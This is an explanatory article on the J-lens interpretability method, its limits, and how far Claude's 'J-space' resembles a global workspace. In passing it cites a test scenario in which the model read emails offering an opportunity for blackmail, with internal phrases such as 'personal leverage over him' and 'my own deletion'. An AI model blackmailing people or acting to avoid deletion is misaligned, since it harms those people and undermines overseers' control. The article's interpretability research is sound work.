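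This is why the J-space isn't a subspace in the mathematical sense. A subspace contains the sum of any two of its members, but adding a sum of 25 J-lens vectors to a sum of 25 others generally gives one that needs 50. A subspace also contains the negative of each member, which the J-space generally does not. The published definition is inconsistent on this point, since the text requires nonnegative amounts but the formula in the appendix allows negative ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, uses "J-space" for the range of layers where the lens works best, but every layer has a J-space, even if some layers' J-spaces contain little of interest.

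To split an activation in two, researchers look for the nearest point in the J-space. That point is the J-space component, and the activation minus that point is the remainder. Searching all 10^100 cones is impossible, so the researchers use gradient pursuit, an algorithm that adds one J-lens vector at a time and readjusts the amounts as it goes. It finds a good approximation but not necessarily the nearest point.

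The split depends on k. For example, let the J-lens vector for "Spanish" be (1, 0), the one for "language" be (0.6, 0.8), and the activation be (5, 2). If k is 1, the nearest point is 5 units of "Spanish", and the remainder is (0, 2). If k is 2, the amount of "Spanish" falls to 3.5 units, which together with 2.5 units of "language" gives exactly (5, 2) and leaves no remainder.

Real activations have far more dimensions, so 25 vectors leave most of the activation unexplained. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to tell them about each of many concepts, then subtracted the average activation for other concepts to get a vector for each one. With k set to 16, the J-space component typically accounted for 6–7% of the vector's variance. For another kind of concept vector, with k set to 25, it accounted for roughly 10–15%. They call the choice of k somewhat arbitrary.

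The remainder is still visible to the lens. If the J-lens vectors span the whole space, any nonzero remainder has a nonzero inner product with at least one of them. Information "outside the J-space" is therefore information that a small set of words doesn't capture, though it can still be related to words.

Splitting an activation can also give a more useful, less repetitive word list than ranking does. A ranking scores each token separately, so near-synonyms such as "big", "bigger" and "large" can fill the top places. Gradient pursuit removes the part of the activation that "big" explains before selecting another word. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses both methods to interpret directions in a model.

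### Comparison with two earlier lenses

The J-lens refines the logit lens, which multiplies a middle-layer vector by the unembedding matrix as if it were the final vector. The logit lens is equivalent to the J-lens with J_ℓ set to the identity matrix. It works well in late layers because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a late-layer vector has few additions left and resembles the final one. In earlier layers, the model may represent the same concept along a different direction, and the output becomes unreadable. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* cites earlier findings that the logit lens is biased towards certain tokens and fails completely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

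The tuned lens deals with the changing directions by training. For each layer, it fits a matrix and a constant vector that bring the resulting word probabilities as close as possible to the model's final output. This makes it good at predicting the output but bad at showing how the model gets there. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The three lenses gave these top-ranked words:

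| Lens | How it translates a middle layer | Top words, from earlier to later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Treats the vector as if it were final | Fragments such as "vah" until 58% of the depth, then "Mars", then "red" |
| Tuned lens | Uses a map trained to match the output | "red" from 38% of the depth onwards |
| J-lens | Uses the average effect of small changes | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

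Nanda explains the tuned lens's behaviour by comparing a regression with a derivative. A regression uses anything in the activation that helps to predict the result. If the activation indicates a question about the colour of Mars, "red" is a good prediction even before the model has computed the answer. A Jacobian measures the effect of adding an infinitesimal amount of a concept, which is too little to trigger the further processing that a large amount would. This can't be the whole explanation, because even a tiny change to "France" may raise the score of "Paris" when the context already calls for the capital, so the averaging must also contribute.

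Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, including multi-step factual questions, arithmetic and rhyming poems. Each prompt should lead the model to compute a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the input nor the predicted output. They measured the highest rank each lens gave that concept in any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step questions and word associations but substantial for the rest. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost none of the concepts for word associations and poetry, where the next token was only a full stop or a new line.

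To test whether the model uses what each lens finds, the researchers removed the activation's component along that lens's vector for the intermediate concept and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. On the multi-step questions, removing the J-lens component changed the probabilities about twice as much as removing the component for either of the other lenses. Coordinate swaps, which exchange one concept for another, also worked substantially more often with J-lens vectors.

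The tuned lens, however, was the best at predicting the next token, and the J-lens was the worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider the J-lens's weakness at this task an advantage, and the Mars example shows that it is one for finding intermediate steps. But all the concepts in these tests had single-token names, so the results show how the J-lens performs under favourable conditions.

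Independent evidence suggests a smaller advantage. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) applies the J-lens and the logit lens to Minerva-7B, a much smaller model, to find words that are active inside it but suppressed in its output. In each of four layer ranges, the J-lens detected suppressed words on two to four more prompts than the logit lens. In the later middle layers, the J-lens detected them on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21, and all four disagreements favoured the J-lens. The paper calls this "absolute dominance", but if neither lens were better, four disagreements would all favour the same lens one time in eight.

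The logit lens also remains useful. Gurnee and colleagues say it captures much of the same content in the layers where it works. Earlier researchers had already used it to find an intermediate concept and change a model's answer, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* goes too far in calling it largely useless for interventions.

### What a list of single words leaves out

When a concept's name takes several tokens, the J-lens can show only pieces of it. When Claude read emails that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, the lens showed only "black", and a reader had to guess the rest. "Photosynthesis" appeared as "phot". Nanda notes that many models split numbers into separate digits, so a model may have an internal direction for twenty-two but no matching token.

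Researchers can work around this. To find names in open models, *Silent Dissent* looks for the first token of each substantial word in the name and takes the best rank among them. Different names can start with the same token, so the method discards any token shared by two candidates in a question. It also compares each result with the rate for an unrelated control name, because some tokens will reach the top 100 by chance.

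A word list also omits the relations between concepts. A reader might guess from "spider", "legs" and "eight" that a spider has eight legs, but can't tell from "Ann", "Bob" and "owes" who owes whom. To answer a question about the debt correctly, the model has to distinguish Ann owing Bob from Bob owing Ann. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may organise concepts into roles or relations, which the lens can't show because it treats concepts as independent.

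In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the lists are mostly noise. The model may still be doing low-level work on the text, with nothing yet to put into words, or the lens may fail because these layers are so far from the output. The J-lens vectors there occupy only a few dimensions, so the lens has little ability to distinguish one word from another. The noise is therefore poor evidence that the early layers contain no reportable content.

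Even in the middle layers, the researchers sometimes can't make sense of the lens's top words, and they haven't measured how often this happens. Nanda expects the lens both to miss concepts and to show some that aren't there.

### Reading words and phrases of several tokens

Gurnee and colleagues made two attempts to go beyond single tokens. The template lens starts from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude writes short passages that lead up to it and stop just before it. The researchers run the model on these passages and average its activations at the last position, which gives a typical activation, μ(w), for a model about to say w. The template for the word is then:

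t(w) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ(w) − μ)

Here μ is the average over all words. The covariance matrix Σ measures how much activations vary in each direction, and λI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. Multiplying by the inverse reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot regardless of the next word.

This looks very different from an average derivative, but a result called Stein's lemma connects them. For activations x that follow a normal distribution, and any smooth function g:

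average of ∇g(x) = Σ⁻¹ × average of g(x)(x − μ)

If g(x) is the probability that the next word is w, the left side is the average effect of a small change in x on that probability, which is close to what the J-lens measures. The right side is the overall probability of w times the template, without the λ correction. Real activations aren't normally distributed, so this only suggests why the two methods might behave alike.

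The template lens found "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. When the researchers asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and swapped the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven one, the model's answer changed from "Russian" to "German". On 126 multi-step questions, the J-lens became much worse at finding the intermediate concept as the concept's name got longer, while the template lens worked about equally well for names of one to four tokens.

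It also has some of the tuned lens's faults, because both learn from the model's upcoming output. It sometimes shows the answer too early, and a few words appear near the top of its rankings for no apparent reason. In the final layer, where the next word should be easy to read, that word was among the top ten only 67% of the time. Each template needs a few hundred forward passes, so the full list takes millions, and the lens can't find a word that isn't on the list.

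The oracle lens doesn't need a list. The researchers trained one model, the reconstructor, to produce a template vector for any phrase, and then froze it. They trained a second model, the oracle, to take an activation from Haiku 4.5 and generate phrases for it. The oracle's reward depended on how closely a sum of the phrases' vectors, with nonnegative weights, could reproduce the activation. In the blackmail scenario, the oracle produced phrases such as "personal leverage over him", which the J-lens could only have shown as separate words.

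At most positions, the oracle's phrases resemble a continuation of the text. At punctuation and other boundaries, they often comment on the situation instead. When the model had just read the timestamp on an email announcing that an AI system would be wiped, one phrase compared this to "my own deletion". Nothing similar appeared when the researchers had the model continue the text from that point.

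On average, the oracle's phrases explain 31% of the whitened variance of activations during the model's replies. Whitening rescales the activations to vary equally in every direction, so this figure isn't comparable with the J-space percentages, which use ordinary variance. A model trained to write phrases may also invent details. Gurnee and colleagues think that freezing the reconstructor reduces this risk, because the two models can't adapt to each other. But the model could still be rewarded for a phrase with only one or two accurate words and the rest filled in to make it fluent.

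### Whether the findings follow from the definition

Erik Hoel argues in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* that the J-lens selects directions by their effect on what the model says, so finding that effect isn't surprising. He describes the lens as measuring "smeared reportability", where the smearing comes from averaging. He thinks most of Anthropic's other findings follow from reportability, because information could hardly be reportable without also being available for reasoning and generalisation. He also suggests that evidence of broadcasting might only mean that later layers are more likely to use highly reportable information.

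Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they expected some relationship between the lens and the model's words "by construction", and that their first experiments were meant to confirm it. But their definition doesn't involve reasoning, or imply that only some tasks need the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache report that Jack Lindsey, who supervised the research, told them the team had looked for reportable representations and then found that the rest of the network used them in flexible reasoning.

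This reply largely succeeds for reasoning. The vector for "spider" is by definition the direction that most increases the score of the word "spider". When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it outputs neither "spider" nor "ant", yet exchanging the components along those two words' vectors changes its answer from 8 to 6. The definition doesn't guarantee this result, because the model could have used one representation to output "spider" and another to look up the number of legs. People seem to have separate representations for report and for grasping in the size illusion. Hoel's claim that reportable information must also be used in reasoning is therefore empirical and could have been false of Claude.

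The reply is weaker when researchers compare the J-space component of a concept with the remainder. They judge reasoning by the model's output, and the lens selects directions that have a large average effect on output. The J-space component would therefore tend to affect the output more than the remainder does, whatever its role in reasoning. This selection effect can't explain why the new answer is the correct one for ants, but it could exaggerate the difference between the two components.

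Some of the selectivity could also come from how the J-space is defined. A specialised circuit, such as one that decides where to break a line, may affect the output only in particular contexts, and averaging removes effects of that kind. The information it uses would then tend to fall outside the J-space. But this doesn't explain why number words appeared in the readout once the researchers asked about the length of the line. It also doesn't explain the Spanish passage, where "Spanish" was in the readout but the continuation didn't depend on it. If J-lens vectors just had strong effects on all output, swapping in "French" should have disturbed the continuation too.

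Hoel's broader complaint, which none of this answers, is about consciousness. If verbal report is the evidence that a system is conscious, and a theory predicts consciousness from reportability, the prediction and the evidence come from the same source and can never conflict. Hoel calls this "strict dependency" and considers it a sign that a theory can't be tested. The spider experiment doesn't resolve this problem because it shows only what the information does.

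The functional claim would be stronger if researchers could find the same set of representations without using output words, for example by looking for directions that many circuits use. Gurnee and colleagues define a distance that could compare the result with the J-space. For each activation x, let d_F(x) and d_G(x) be the distances from x to the nearest points in two candidate spaces, F and G. The distance between the spaces is then:

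Δ(F, G) = √(average of (d_F(x) − d_G(x))²)

Two spaces count as close if they leave almost the same amount of each activation unexplained, even if they have no vectors in common. But they could still capture different parts of the activation, so researchers would need to intervene on both and check that the same answers changed.

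## How far the J-space resembles a global workspace

According to global workspace theory, information enters the brain's workspace late and abruptly, only a little fits at once, contents compete for space, and many other processes can use whatever gets in. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measures each of these features in Claude. The measurements also help to show which computations can bypass the J-space, since it is small and missing from some layers and so can't take part in every computation.

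### Where the workspace layers begin and end

Gurnee and colleagues ran their analyses on 25 evenly spaced layers, numbered from 0 to 100 by depth. They checked whether each pair of layers arranges the vocabulary the same way, for example whether the J-lens vectors for two related words lie close together in both. The layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third, a long middle stretch and a short final one.

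The word lists change at about the same depths. One sign is how far the top few scores stand out from the rest, which the researchers measured as excess kurtosis:

excess kurtosis = average of ((s − m) / σ)⁴ − 3

Here s is a token's score, m is the mean score and σ is the standard deviation. The fourth power gives extreme scores a lot of weight, and subtracting 3 makes the result zero for a normal distribution. Excess kurtosis stays near zero through the first third of the network and then rises. At about the same depth, the top-scoring word starts to stay the same from one position in the text to the next more often than expected by chance, which suggests that it describes the topic or the task and not just the current token. In the last few layers this persistence fades, and the top-scoring words match the token the model is about to output.

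The researchers place the workspace layers between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. They sampled 25 layers, spaced about four percentage points apart, so the boundaries can't be more precise than that. Sampling so few layers also makes changes between layers look sharper than they are. The late boundary is partly a judgement made after the fact, because the next token sometimes appears in the readout well before 92%.

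A bigger problem with the early boundary is that all these statistics come from the J-lens, which may fail in early layers. Without the lens, using only the model's weights, the researchers found that the directions MLP neurons write to connect unusually strongly with the next layer's attention weights around 38% of the way through the model, and that this effect soon fades. So something changes at that depth, but this doesn't show that the earlier layers have nothing to report.

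If the first third of the model's layers contain nothing the model can report, any computation it finishes there bypasses the J-space. Combining the names "Michael" and "Jordan" into a representation of one person may be an example. A chain of reasoning that uses the J-space has to fit into the remaining layers or continue at a later token.

### Settling on one interpretation

Dehaene and Naccache describe entry into the brain's workspace as "ignition". About a quarter of a second after a stimulus, activity suddenly amplifies itself and spreads, including back to the circuits that first processed the stimulus. If the stimulus is at the threshold of awareness, ignition happens on some trials and not others, with few cases in between.

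Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar by giving Claude a country name that was a blend of two. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the initial vector for the country with a mixture:

e = (1 − α) e(B) + α e(A)

At α = 0 the input is country B, and at α = 1 it is country A. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and measured how far the activation x at each layer had moved from its value for pure B, b, towards its value for pure A, a:

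share = (x − b) · (a − b) / |a − b|²

In the early layers, the share rises smoothly with α, so a blend that is 30% country A gives a share of roughly 0.3. From about layer 38 onwards, the share is usually near 0 or 1 and switches abruptly between them as α passes a threshold. The J-lens readout shows the country's name after a few layers if the input is clear, but it doesn't show a name for the most ambiguous blends until layer 38.

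This measurement of the share doesn't use the J-lens, so it supports the idea that layer 38 matters in the model's own computation. But the range of α over which the share goes from 10% to 90% narrows steeply between layers 21 and 42, both in the J-space and in the rest of the activation, so the change isn't confined to layer 38 or to the J-space. The blends settle on one country somewhat earlier and more sharply in the J-space. Halfway through the network, the most ambiguous blends have mostly settled there, while many are still near the midpoint outside it. A little later, they have settled in both.

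The blend experiment also differs from ignition in important ways. Ignition concerns whether a stimulus enters the workspace at all, so a person can fail to see a faint word. The blend forces a choice between two countries, and no blend was designed to leave the model with no country. In the brain, the same stimulus can enter the workspace on one trial and not on another, whereas Claude's outcomes varied across different sentences and pairs of countries. A forward pass also has no route back to its early layers, so the model can't amplify the original signal there.

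Dehaene and Naccache think ignition in the J-space has not yet been fully demonstrated. They suggest taking a model that accepts images and showing it the same picture at different levels of contrast. If the J-space has ignition, its content should switch on at a threshold of contrast, while activity in earlier layers rises steadily.

The rest of the activation also settles on one country, so a computation that bypasses the J-space doesn't have to work with an unresolved blend of countries. Claude could recognise something definitely as France and use that in a routine task without the J-space.

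### How much fits into the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues give several figures for capacity, which look inconsistent until one sees what each of them counts.

| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors active at one position and layer | About 25 |
| Share of activation variance that these vectors explain | At most 10% |
| Unrelated words from a list, present in any workspace layer | About 6 |
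| Unrelated words from a list, present in a single layer | 1 or 2 |

The figure of 25 is a median count of J-lens vectors. It comes from approximating each activation with more and more vectors until adding another improved the fit by less than a random direction would. One thought can activate many vectors, so the count can exceed the number of ideas. For example, after Claude had read only the word "shark" in a list of animals, the readout already contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean".

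To get the figures of six and one or two, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and looked at the readout after each comma. They counted a word as present if it ranked in the top 25. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any point, however long the list grew. That count uses each word's best rank across the workspace layers. Different layers can hold different words, so the number at a single layer is lower.

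When all 80 words belonged to one category, nearly all of them appeared in the readout within the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet and so couldn't have been remembering. The researchers conclude that the model was representing the category, which activates the vectors for its members. When the list switched from animals to colours, the animals largely disappeared after a single colour word. Within a category, words stayed in the readout long after the model had read them, so a change of subject removes them rather than the passage of time.

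Dehaene and Naccache point out that 25 items is more than the three or four usually estimated for human working memory. But they think reading the contents out as separate words may inflate the number, and that the J-space may contain something closer to a single "state of mind" with many facets. The list results fit this, though the match between six and four means little because a rank in a word list and a person's recall are very different measures.

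The 10% figure concerns how much of the activation lies outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues examined that remainder with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations down into a large dictionary of features. Excluding features that merely promote the next token, at most about 15% line up closely with a few J-lens vectors. The others often represent bookkeeping details, such as the loop variable in a piece of code or the first digit of a page range in a citation. This leaves plenty of room for computation outside the J-space, but variance measures only size, and a small component can still be essential to a task.

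The model may still be able to use a word that has dropped out of the J-space, because attention can retrieve what the model computed at any earlier position in an earlier layer. In a task that requires 20 unrelated words, the model therefore doesn't have to hold them all in the J-space and can retrieve each one when needed. In people, the contents of working memory fade within seconds, although some researchers think that the brain also stores items in temporary changes to synapses and reactivates them when needed.

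### Competition between two tasks

If the workspace is small, two demanding tasks should interfere with each other, as they do in people. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by having Claude copy a sentence about an old painting while thinking about either two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or a concept and a calculation, 3² − 2.

The two concepts hardly affected each other. At tokens where one was in the top ten of the readout, the other was also in the top ten with probability 0.46, compared with 0.53 in a control that looked for the second concept in a separate prompt asking for it alone. For a concept paired with a computed answer, the probability was 0.09, compared with 0.29 in the control. In one example, fruit words appeared at "ook" in "crookedly", and the answer to a sum appeared a few tokens later, at "on".

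Because the list has only ten places, the answer and other number words could displace the fruit without affecting the underlying activation. The length of the list can't be the whole explanation, since the two concepts fit in the same ten places with little difficulty. It could still exaggerate the effect, because the researchers counted words rather than measuring how much of the activation each task took up.

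The interference between tasks was modest over the whole sentence. The computed answer reached the top five somewhere in the sentence on 95% of trials when it was the only extra task, and on 72% when the model also had to think about a concept. Claude seems to avoid much of the conflict by using different tokens for different tasks. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as evidence of limited capacity but say the limits may not resemble human ones.

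Interference could also help identify tasks that bypass the J-space. Two tasks that both need the J-space should interfere with each other at the same token, while a task that doesn't need it should be unaffected. Copying the sentence may be such a task, because the word to be copied dominates the readout only in the last few layers. To establish this, the researchers would have to show that copying stays accurate as the hidden tasks get harder.

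### Broadcasting

A workspace also has to make its contents widely available. In a transformer, information can spread to later layers at the same position and to later positions in the text.

For the spread across layers, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the next MLP block responds to a vector v of length one:

gain(v) = |MLP(v)| / median |MLP(r)|

Here r stands for random vectors of the same length. The gain for J-lens vectors rises to about 10 in the workspace layers, while the gain for the directions that individual neurons write to stays near 1 throughout. The measurement is approximate because the block normally receives a whole activation rather than an isolated direction.

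The definition of the J-lens may also account for part of the result, because directions that MLP blocks amplify are more likely to have a large effect on the output. Sparse autoencoder features offer a partial check because they are found without using the output. Among these features, those most closely aligned with the J-space had the highest gain, and in the early workspace layers their gain exceeded that of the J-lens vectors. But the researchers still used the J-lens to decide which features were aligned.

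A few neurons could produce a large response, so the researchers also measured how many neurons connect to the J-space. They compared each neuron's weights with equal numbers of J-lens vectors and directions from neurons in a neighbouring layer. A J-lens vector was the closest match for about 15% of neurons before the workspace layers and 60–65% of neurons within them. Neurons mostly read from the J-space in the early workspace layers and write to it in the later ones.

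Attention heads copy information between positions. The researchers looked for heads that strongly transmit J-lens vectors and keep them recognisable, so that the vector for "lightning" still resembles "lightning" more than other words after it is copied to another position. They then switched off the top 1% of heads on these two criteria and compared the effects with those of switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

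Switching off these few heads changed the J-space considerably. In the worst-affected layers, 67% of the top 25 words remained, compared with 86% in the control. When the researchers planted a concept in the model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything, it named the concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching off random heads did not lower the 54% rate. This is stronger evidence of broadcasting than the analysis of the weights, because it shows that the model needs these few heads to carry the concept to where it gives its report.

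The model's most likely next token, however, changed at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% in the control. Most next-token predictions apparently don't need what these heads carry. These predictions may still need the J-space, since most of its content survived and the model may recompute some of it at each position.

### Loops and separate modules

The brain's workspace has loops of activity and separate specialised processors, and neither has an obvious counterpart in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues argue that stacked layers can do the same work as a loop for as many cycles as there are layers. They can also do more, because each layer has its own weights while a loop reuses the same ones. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for example, 21 reached the top of the readout first, then 42 about eight percentage points deeper in the network, and 49 only in the final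 layers.

For longer thoughts, the model has to write tokens and read them back. This channel is narrow because one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits. A loop in the brain, by contrast, can keep a rich pattern of activity going without putting it into words.

Dehaene and Naccache accept that depth and repeated output may make up for some of the missing recurrence. They still regard its absence as a key difference, because the brain is active without any input, and this spontaneous activity changes in sleep and under anaesthesia, whereas Claude is active only when someone runs it on a text.

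Gurnee and colleagues concede that they have no evidence of clearly separated, specialised modules outside the J-space, and that a transformer has no obvious equivalent of a visual or auditory system feeding into the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache expect the brain to have specialised workspace neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else. Gurnee and colleagues add that recent recordings from monkeys hint at a similar overlapping code in the prefrontal cortex.

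A computation that bypasses the J-space therefore runs in the same part of the model as one that uses it, and the two may share layers, and even neurons, at the same time. Researchers can't identify it by where it happens, and switching off neurons would affect both kinds of processing.

### How the commentators judge the comparison

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. They are particularly impressed that the workspace emerged in training without anyone designing it, which suggests to them that brains and machines may arrive at the same solution to the problem of flexible thought. As developers of global workspace theory they are not neutral, and the Anthropic team revised the paper partly in response to their questions. The exchange was also useful, because their first draft asked for tests of all-or-none entry and of interference between tasks,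 and the team's later analyses could have contradicted their view.

The other commentaries in the collection by Dehaene and colleagues are also favourable but more guarded. Nanda is less sure of the finer details, and Butlin and his co-authors are uncertain about experience.

How much the resemblance matters depends partly on whether the theory is right about brains. Dehaene and Naccache consider ignition and limited capacity well established, and cite a 2021 experiment that found the split between outcomes even when participants didn't have to report anything. Proponents of other theories interpret these findings differently. According to recurrent processing theory, for example, a single sweep through a network is unconscious however far it gets, and a representation becomes conscious only when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. On that view, Claude's forward pass lacks the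 return signals that consciousness requires. Gurnee and colleagues answer that the theory rests on evidence that conscious perception takes time, and that the number of processing steps may matter rather than the loops that provide them.

The measurements of Claude don't settle this dispute, because a language model can have a workspace whether or not the brain's workspace explains consciousness. The theory has still been useful for suggesting experiments. Dehaene and Naccache proposed, among other things, adapting the conditioning test in which people must link two events across a delay. Jack Lindsey of the Anthropic team devised a version in which the first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, removing J-space content made the model worse at supplying the last word when other words separated it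 from the first, but not when the two were adjacent.

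## How to test whether a computation depends on the J-space

Most of the measurements behind the comparison with the brain show what the J-space contains, but not what the model uses it for. When Claude completes the sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in the middle layers and the output is "8". The model may have identified the animal and then recalled how many legs it has. But the readout would look the same if the model went directly from "legs" and "spins webs" to "8", and worked out "spider" separately in case the word was needed later.

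Researchers have found directions that predict a concept but have little effect. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary probes with probes confined to directions that strongly affect later layers. Confining a probe mostly preserved its ability to detect a concept and made its direction much better at changing the model's behaviour, particularly in early and middle layers. The ordinary probes had evidently relied in part on directions with little effect.

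Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation with causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics. Suppose a drug prevents strokes and doctors think it works by lowering blood pressure, which would make blood pressure the mediator. They could lower patients' blood pressure without the drug and see whether strokes become rarer. Or they could give the drug, hold blood pressure at its old level, and see whether the benefit disappears.

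In the language model, the text plays the part of the drug, and the "spider" representation is the suspected mediator. Let A(x, m) be the model's score for the answer "6" when it reads text x and the mediator has content m. Then:

Effect through the mediator: A(spider text, ant content) − A(spider text, spider content)

Effect by other routes: A(ant text, spider content) − A(spider text, spider content)

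Statisticians call these the indirect effect and the direct effect. Both are hard to measure in patients, because nobody can set a person's blood pressure exactly without changing anything else. In a language model, a researcher can overwrite any number during a forward pass and then rerun the same text without the change. The two effects don't always add up to the total. If either route alone is enough to produce "6", each effect will be as large as the total.

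### The coordinate swap

Gurnee and colleagues change the mediator with a coordinate swap, which exchanges the amounts of two J-lens vectors in an activation h. These are v_s, the vector for the source concept that the model arrived at by itself, and v_t, the vector for the target concept that the researchers want in its place.

V = [v_s v_t]

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

The columns of V are the two vectors. Multiplying h by the pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the amounts c_s and c_t that bring c_s v_s + c_t v_t as close as possible to h. The swap exchanges c_s and c_t, and the last line adds the resulting difference to the activation.

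For example, let v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 0.4, 5). Of the two vectors, only v_t has a nonzero second coordinate, so its amount is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. This contributes 0.3 to the first coordinate, which leaves 1.7 for v_s. Swapping the amounts changes c = (1.7, 0.5) to (0.5, 1.7), and the new activation is h′ = (1.52, 1.36, 5).

The 5 stays the same because neither vector has a component in that direction. Anything else the activation encodes at right angles to both vectors would also stay the same. The two words also trade places in the readout. Before the final rescaling, the source's score falls from 2 to 1.52 and the target's rises from 1.52 to 2. The scores swap exactly here because both vectors have the same length.

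Rearranging the formula shows how large the change will be:

h′ − h = (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

In the example, this is 1.2 × (−0.4, 0.8, 0). If an activation contains equal amounts of both concepts, or neither concept, the swap doesn't change it. The method can therefore redirect a computation only if the source concept is already present.

Gurnee and colleagues make the swap at every token position and over a range of layers. Changing a single position would leave the original concept at the others, where attention could still retrieve it.

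### Two-hop questions

The spider prompt, where swapping in "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6, is a two-hop question. The model has to identify the animal as a spider, which it never writes down, and then recall that spiders have eight legs. An intervention that only damaged the activation might also stop the model from answering "8", but it would be unlikely to produce the right number for ants.

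The researchers repeated this with 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each target at random from the same category as the true intermediate. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fits the target became the model's top choice. Swaps succeeded 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5. Haiku had only about eight fewer successes out of 50 than each of the other two, so the difference may be due to chance.

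The mediator can also be a plan. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude finishes the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." "Fight" is already in the readout at the start of the second line. Swapping it for "light" makes the line end in "morning light", so the planned last word influenced the word before it. In another example, the prompt is a request in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The readout includes the English words "big" and "bigger", and swapping them for "long" and "longer" changes the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long".

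The spider result has another possible explanation. The J-lens vector for "spider" may overlap with the one for "8", so that swapping in "ant" also brings in some "6". The model could then output "6" without looking up how many legs an ant has. To test this, the researchers also swapped "8" for "6" directly, and applied both kinds of swap to different ranges of layers. The direct swap acts on whatever "8" the activation contains, including any that comes with "spider". If the spider swap worked only through the overlap, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

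In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer. This is good evidence that the model typically uses the intermediate before it has worked out the answer. But because this is a median, the intermediate swap may still have inserted the answer directly on some prompts. The comparison also includes only trials in which the swap succeeded.

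### Splitting a concept in two

The rest of the activation may also represent the spider and influence the answer just as much. To compare the J-space with the rest, the researchers needed a representation of the intermediate that didn't come from the J-lens.

They built one for each of 90 two-hop prompts. To represent China, for example, they averaged activations from prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the intermediates. They split the result into a J-space component, made of 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder that contained most of the variance, and swapped each part separately.

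| What the researchers swapped | Model gives the target's answer |
|---|---|
| The two J-lens vectors, as before | 60% |
| The J-space component | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with J-space coordinates clamped | 6% |

The remainder changed the answer less than half as often as the much smaller J-space component. Later layers might have used the remainder directly, or they might have computed "France" from it and written "France" into the J-space, which then changed the answer. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers repeated the swap with the J-space coordinates for the intermediate clamped to their values from an undisturbed run, so that "France" couldn't enter the J-space. The swap then succeeded on about 5 of the 90 prompts, down from about 25, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the J-space.

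But clamping the J-space to its values from the undisturbed run keeps China in as well as keeping France out. Later layers then receive "China" from the J-space and "France" from the remainder, and the 6% figure shows that the answer usually follows the J-space. The test doesn't show whether the remainder could produce the answer alone, with neither country in the J-space. The J-space component also has a built-in advantage, because the lens selects directions with large average effects on output.

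The difference was even larger when the model only had to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the J-space component put the target among the model's top five outputs on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. With clamping, swapping the remainder had no effect.

### One vector in many questions

If the J-space broadcasts its contents, many different computations should be able to use the same vector. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by replacing the "France" vector with the "China" vector on prompts about the country's capital, main language and continent. The same swap led the model to answer correctly for China on all three. If the swap worked only because the "China" vector already contained the answers, the vector would have to include some "Beijing", some "Chinese" and some "Asia", and the model would have to select the right one for each question.

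The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. Each category had four items, which give 12 ordered pairs to swap, so there were 192 swaps in total. Of these, 76 succeeded. At double strength, where the researchers subtracted twice as much of the source and added twice as much of the target, 101 succeeded. Results differed greatly by category, with 42 of 48 swaps succeeding for countries and none of 48 for relations between numbers.

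Doubling the intervention's strength produced 25 more successes, so at least some of the other 116 failed because the intervention was too weak. These failures therefore don't show that the computations bypass the J-space. The researchers also measured each concept's workspace loading, the cosine similarity between its J-lens vector and the activation before any intervention. Loading predicted success well, and was highest for countries and lowest for number words. The formula for the swap suggests why loading matters. If the activation contains hardly any of the source concept, c_s − c_t is usually close to zero, so the swap barely changes the activation.

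### Other reasons why a swap can fail

A swap may have no effect because it is made at the wrong layer. *MicroLens* (2026) gives an example in which Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, had to supply the opposite of "undue". Swapping "undue" for "rural" changed the answer from "due" to "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12, the J-lens showed only formatting marks for both words. From layer 21 onwards, later tokens had already taken up the word, so changing it at its original position made no difference.

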